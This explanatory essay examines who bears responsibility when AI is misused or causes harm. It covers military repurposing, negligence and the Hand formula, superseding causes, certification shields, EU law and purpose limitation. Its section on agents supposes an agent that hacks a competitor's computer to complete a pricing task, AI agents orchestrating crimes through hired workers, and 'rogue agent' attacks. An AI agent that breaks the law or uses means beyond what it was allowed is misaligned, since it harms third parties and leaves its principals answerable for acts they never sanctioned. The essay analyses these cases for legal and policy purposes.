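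Trusilo and Danks consider military use of civilian AI so easy to foresee that they see no need to define "reasonably" foreseeable more exactly. One of their examples is Palantir's demonstration of a battlefield assistant that used an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. They found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for war. But if nearly every civilian system could foreseeably help an army, foreseeability can't distinguish a careless developer from a careful one. The distinction depends on how much the developer contributed to the harm and what it could have done to prevent it.

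### Would someone else have released it anyway?

A developer may say that its release contributed nothing because a rival would have supplied the same thing, and this is sometimes true. For example, after Anthropic refused two military uses, the Pentagon recruited other suppliers.

A supplier that knows what a particular customer intends to do can't defend itself well by saying that the customer could have gone elsewhere. A getaway driver can't excuse himself by saying that the gang had a second driver ready, because he knew what his passengers were planning and still helped them. A company that publishes a model for everyone is more like the firm that made the car, so pointing to the available substitutes is a fairly good defence if the release adds little risk.

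### Is a model like a hammer?

Few people blame a hammer manufacturer when somebody uses a hammer as a weapon. Trusilo and Danks reply that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can improve almost all of them. Aircraft technology lets a missile fly, for example, but AI can also help design the missile and choose its target. This is true, but electricity has nearly as many uses, and people don't usually blame power companies for what weapons factories make.

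The argument's own premises better explain why a hammer's manufacturer is innocent, even though it can foresee that somebody will hit a person with one. The manufacturer contributes little to the harm, because an attacker could do almost as much with a rock, and it has no reasonable precaution to take, because nobody knows how to make a hammer that drives nails but can't break bones. An AI developer in the same position would be innocent too. But developers can often prevent a harmful use of a model while keeping its benign uses. Grok's makers, for example, could have stopped it from undressing strangers in photos while still letting it draw landscapes.

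### Does the user's choice make the harm the user's alone?

A fraudster chooses to commit fraud. But if a landlord gives a stranger the keys to a tenant's flat without asking who he is, and the stranger burgles it, most people would blame both of them, though blaming the landlord doesn't make the burglar any less guilty.

The user's choice affects how much blame the developer deserves. A Grok user only had to type a request, whereas the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT had to collect military dialogues and retrain Llama. When users have to alter a model or defeat its safeguards, more of the result is their own work. Under this argument, a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution isn't to blame, even if a determined user gets past them.

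### What if the use is legitimate defence?

The argument assumes that the use was wrong, which people often dispute in war. Trusilo and Danks mention that Ukraine has used Clearview's face recognition to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators, and that it repurposed Diia, an app for government services, to collect wartime information from the public. Someone who thinks Ukraine is defending itself lawfully may see these uses as a reason to praise the developers.

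This objection also affects the third premise, because the downsides of a precaution include the good uses it prevents. A model that refused every military request would refuse defenders as well as aggressors. But calling a war defensive doesn't justify everything an army does in it, and a company that takes credit for the lives its product saved should accept some responsibility for civilians wrongly killed with it. Unlike a provider of hosted models, a developer that releases open weights can't supply one army and refuse another, so it has to judge the likely mix of uses in advance.

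### Can a developer reduce its responsibility?

Trusilo and Danks say that developers can reduce or even eliminate their responsibility by taking three steps. The first is to test how much a system helps both experts and people without training. For instance, a company could compare how well college students and experienced commanders plan a military operation using the system. The second is to hide digital watermarks in the model's weights and outputs, so that investigators can trace a harmful system to the model it came from. The third is to monitor for use of the system in conflicts and report any such use to a government-run clearing house.

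In Trusilo and Danks's example, activists discover that someone is using AI to spread false stories about an election and report it. A company recognises its own watermark in the material and restricts access to the model. Restricting access would work for a hosted model, but a company that had published the weights could only confirm where the model came from. Trusilo and Danks also acknowledge that a watermark in the weights is useful only if investigators can get hold of the altered model.

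A hospital that pays a cloud company precisely so that nobody reads its files has a privacy objection to monitoring. People who dismiss such objections because most companies already make money from their users' data don't address this case. Testing can increase a company's responsibility. If a test shows that a model would help untrained people plan attacks and the company releases it unchanged, the company can't say it didn't know.

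### Negligence and the Hand formula

Tort law lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wronged them. In American law, the usual claim against a careless company is negligence. The victim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury by that failure.

A well-known test of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The case concerned a barge that sank in New York in January 1944. A tug's crew had readjusted the barge's mooring ropes, and it later broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have saved the barge if he had been there to call them.

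Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the loss it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Hand gave no figures, but he decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner couldn't recover its full loss from the other companies. Part of the danger was other people's carelessness, which he thought the owner should have expected in a crowded wartime harbour. Reasonable care can therefore include guarding against what others might do.

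Suppose a company sells software that imitates voices, and there is a 10 percent chance that criminals will use it to steal $100 million. Making users prove that a voice is their own would cost $3 million and lower the chance to 4 percent:

(0.10 − 0.04) × $100 million = $6 million of expected loss prevented

The check costs $3 million, which is less than $6 million, so the company is negligent if it leaves the check out. Paying staff to listen to every recording as well would cost another $9 million and lower the chance from 4 percent to 1 percent:

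(0.04 − 0.01) × $100 million = $3 million of expected loss prevented

This second precaution costs more than it saves, so the company may leave it out, even though some fraud will probably continue.

The P in the formula should therefore be the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of harm, and the burden should include any trouble the precaution causes honest users. A precaution also saves less if criminals can switch to other tools. If they would commit two-thirds of the prevented fraud with a rival's software, the first check would save only $2 million and would no longer be worth its cost. Courts seldom have figures this clear, and juries mostly decide what a reasonable person would have done.

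### When somebody else's crime breaks the chain

A careless company may still escape liability if another person's wrongdoing comes between its carelessness and the injury. Lawyers call an act that ends liability in this way a superseding cause. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, give the example of a train driver who fails to sound his horn. A careless motorist then pushes another person's car onto the track, and the train hits it. Under an old approach, only the motorist was liable, as the last wrongdoer, but a modern court can divide the damages between the motorist and the train driver.

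Foreseeable crimes don't necessarily break the chain of causation either. Open Casebook's *Class 20* explains the rule in the second *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. A crime is not a superseding cause if it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's negligence, or if its likelihood was what made the conduct negligent. If a hotel leaves its master keys on the front desk, it can't shift all the blame to a thief who takes them. For careless acts by others, California courts ask whether a reasonable person would have found the act "highly extraordinary", according to Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*.

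The third *Restatement* goes further, and Goldberg and Zipursky read it as making people potentially liable whenever they carelessly increase the risk that someone else will do wrong. They argue that this misstates the law, because people generally have no duty to stop others from causing harm. Such a rule could also make a person liable for guaranteeing a car loan for a friend with a violent temper, if the friend later hit someone in a rage.

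Of the cases Goldberg and Zipursky cite, the one most like AI misuse followed the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, when the buildings' owner sued fertiliser manufacturers. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 1999, finding that the manufacturers had no duty to prevent the attack and that their conduct was not its legal cause. But Goldberg and Zipursky think any court would find it careless to hand car keys to someone who is obviously drunk.

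Publishing an open-weight model is more like selling fertiliser, because the developer doesn't know most of its users and some of them will alter the product. A company that keeps serving an account after clear warnings of fraud is more like the person who hands over the keys. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a middle position for AI, in which a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but a developer that negligently built an easily exploited tool may still be partly liable.

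Victims also have to prove that the developer's carelessness made a difference. That may be impossible if nobody knows which model a criminal used, or if he could have done the same with another.

### The economic case for liability

Suppose the voice-imitation company earns $5 million from a product that costs fraud victims $8 million. If it owes them nothing, the product is profitable even though it does more harm than good. If it has to compensate them, it must make the product safer or stop selling it. Economists describe such compensation as making a company bear a cost it would otherwise impose on others.

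Liability also means that legislators don't have to predict every misuse. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) criticised the European Union's plan to write rules by working backwards from a long list of possible harms. The researchers wanted liability to be the main tool, divided according to where the harm originated between developers and the businesses that deploy their models. They thought this would push companies to know what data their models had used and how to retrain a faulty one.

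But liability gives a company little reason to worry about a disaster so large that the company would go bankrupt. It also works poorly for surveillance, where millions of people may each suffer a harm that is hard to prove or that the law doesn't recognise. Governments and their contractors may have legal immunity.

Developers of open models fear that liability would end open release. Suppose a free model gives its users $100 million in benefits and causes $30 million of harm, but earns its developer only $10 million. Society gains $70 million from the release. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $20 million and would probably keep the model private.

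This objection is strongest against strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take a worthwhile precaution. But it may still fear long lawsuits over what it should have done, especially since it can't fix copies that other people have downloaded.

In 2024, California debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would punish original developers for other people's misuse and hold back open-source work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because it singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

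### A shield for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers earn protection from lawsuits over their users' misuse. The government would authorise private bodies to certify companies that meet a heightened standard of care. Companies could choose whether to take part. The private bodies would compete on price and methods, and the government would supervise them to stop them from attracting customers with lax standards.

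Ball thinks such a system might encourage safeguards like monitoring for illegal requests, making models harder to trick and letting the government test them before release. Certification would protect companies only from tort claims, so people could still sue them under civil rights or consumer protection laws.

The advantage over ordinary negligence law is that a developer would know in advance what it had to do, and somebody would check its precautions before anyone was hurt. A jury considers them only after an injury. But a fraud victim could no longer sue a certified developer, and the fraudster may be anonymous or have no money.

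American vaccine law deals with a similar problem through a fund. Since 1988, people with certain vaccine injuries have had to claim first from a national programme funded by a small tax on each dose, and the law has largely protected manufacturers from lawsuits. A 2005 law protects gun manufacturers from most claims over crimes committed with their products, but it requires no safety certificate and created no fund. A law protecting AI developers would be easier to defend if it also provided compensation for victims.

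Ball's proposal could also disadvantage open-weight developers. He acknowledges that they often can't monitor use and can't guarantee that other safeguards will survive, and says the solution is unclear. If certification required monitoring, only hosted models could qualify for the shield. Ball thinks the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweigh their added risks at present, so a certifying body might need a separate standard for them, based on testing and training data.

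### Harm that no user asked for

Much of the American debate in 2026 has concerned harm that neither the developer nor the user intended. AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, can cause such harm without anyone repurposing them. For example, a shop owner might ask an agent to find out what her competitors charge, and the agent might do that job unlawfully by breaking into one of their computers.

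In such a case no human criminal stands between the developer and the victim, so the developer can't easily argue that someone else's choice broke the chain of causation. But foreseeability is harder to establish. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that neither a developer nor a user can predict each step an agent will take. They can foresee that some harm may occur, which helps to establish a duty of care but doesn't show how to divide the fault between them. Strict liability avoids part of this difficulty. For example, the owner of an animal known to be dangerous is usually liable for a bite even without having predicted whom it would bite.

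*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines AI agents that hire people online to do physical jobs. An agent with a lawful goal could arrange a crime using workers who each know only their own small task. An AI system can't have criminal intent in law, and the people involved may have had none, so perhaps nobody would be guilty. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, and developers strictly liable for harm to the public and for risks to society as a whole. Krook would also punish anyone who knowingly bypasses a model's safeguards.

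Several proposals in Congress concern harm of this kind:

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, under both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
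- A draft by Senate negotiators would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

None of these had become law by early December 2026. The Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflict over who will pay.

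Public discussion often mixes liability for misuse with liability for an agent's unintended actions. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan effort to make companies and users liable for "misuse", but also reports that the effort's supporters want to prevent attacks by rogue agents. A law limited to agents' unintended actions would not cover the Iranian operators who used ChatGPT to write as invented journalists, because ChatGPT did what they asked. A broad duty of care might cover such misuse, depending on how Congress defined the duty.

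### What European law requires

*Searching for Harmonised Rules*, by Ruschemeier and Bareis, describes the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, as the first binding law to regulate AI across industries. The Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as certain software for hiring or policing, to assess and reduce the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It defines this as a use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of them until as late as August 2028.

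The provider itself states the intended purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, criticised this rule in an earlier version of the Act because a company could keep its product out of the high-risk category by the way it described it. Separate rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that smaller models can also cause serious harm.

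The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If a company sells translation software to offices and armies, the Act can regulate the software sold to offices but not an army's use of it to translate intercepted calls. Trusilo and Danks, writing about the 2021 draft, argued that the boundary between civilian and military AI is blurred and may not exist, because the same system can serve civilians and soldiers.

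The AI Act can lead to fines but doesn't compensate victims. They can seek compensation under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it.

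The directive is stricter than American negligence law about other people's wrongdoing. If a product's poor security lets a criminal cause an injury, the criminal's role doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. But a product isn't defective merely because somebody can misuse it. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the directive's introduction, includes misuse only if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Pointing a robot vacuum cleaner at a staircase might qualify, but turning a camera drone into a bomber almost certainly wouldn't.

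The directive also covers only certain losses, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and destroyed data. Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination don't count by themselves. The victims of the voice fraud therefore couldn't use the directive to recover their money. Someone whom police wrongly detained after a face match could claim under it only if the detention also injured them.

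EU product liability rules exempt free and open-source software if nobody supplies it commercially. A business that builds a free model into a paid product can be liable for it, and so can a company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others. These rules protect volunteers, but courts may have to decide whether a large company acts commercially when it gives away a model to promote its other services. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence rules.

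### Extending purpose limitation to trained models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose a rule aimed at repurposing. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that the existing rule, purpose limitation, restricts new uses of personal data, with exceptions such as consent. But a trained model may contain no personal data, and then the existing rule doesn't control where the model is used.

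In one hypothetical case, a hospital's psychiatric patients volunteer recordings of their voices for research. Researchers remove the patients' identities and train a model that predicts depression or anxiety from speech. An insurance company then buys the model and uses it on people who call about a policy. Data protection law covers the insurer's use of the callers' voices, but the callers may have to consent if they want insurance. The law doesn't stop the hospital from selling the model, even though the patients volunteered their recordings to help medicine.

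Under the proposal, people could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. A company that obtained an anonymous dataset would also have to find out its original purpose. Ordinary data protection mainly protects the people whose data an organisation holds, but this rule would also protect anyone the model might be used on, including callers who had never been to the hospital.

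Before training a model, a developer would have to assess how others might reuse it, including in ways the developer didn't intend. If any of these uses were high-risk, the developer would have to register the model with a public authority. The authority could allow open publication, or require the developer to host the model and give access only for suitable purposes. If the developer published the weights, it would also have to publish its risk assessment, and everyone who used or altered the model would have to respect the stated purpose.

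Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that this rule would make open release more acceptable by reducing abuse. Victims and regulators could enforce it against later users, which makes it stronger than a developer's licence. But violations on a private computer would be as hard to detect as licence violations are, and a foreign army could ignore the law as easily as the ChatBIT researchers ignored Meta's terms. The rule would probably work best against insurers, employers and other businesses that regulators can inspect.

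Much would also depend on how broadly developers described their purposes. If the hospital wrote "medical care", another clinic could test whether the hospital's model also detects Parkinson's disease, but that useful experiment might be illegal if the stated purpose were "research on depression". General-purpose models are a bigger problem, because their training data comes from millions of people who wrote for different reasons. A strict reading could forbid most such models, while a purpose as broad as "answering questions and translating text" would let an intelligence agency translate a population's phone calls.
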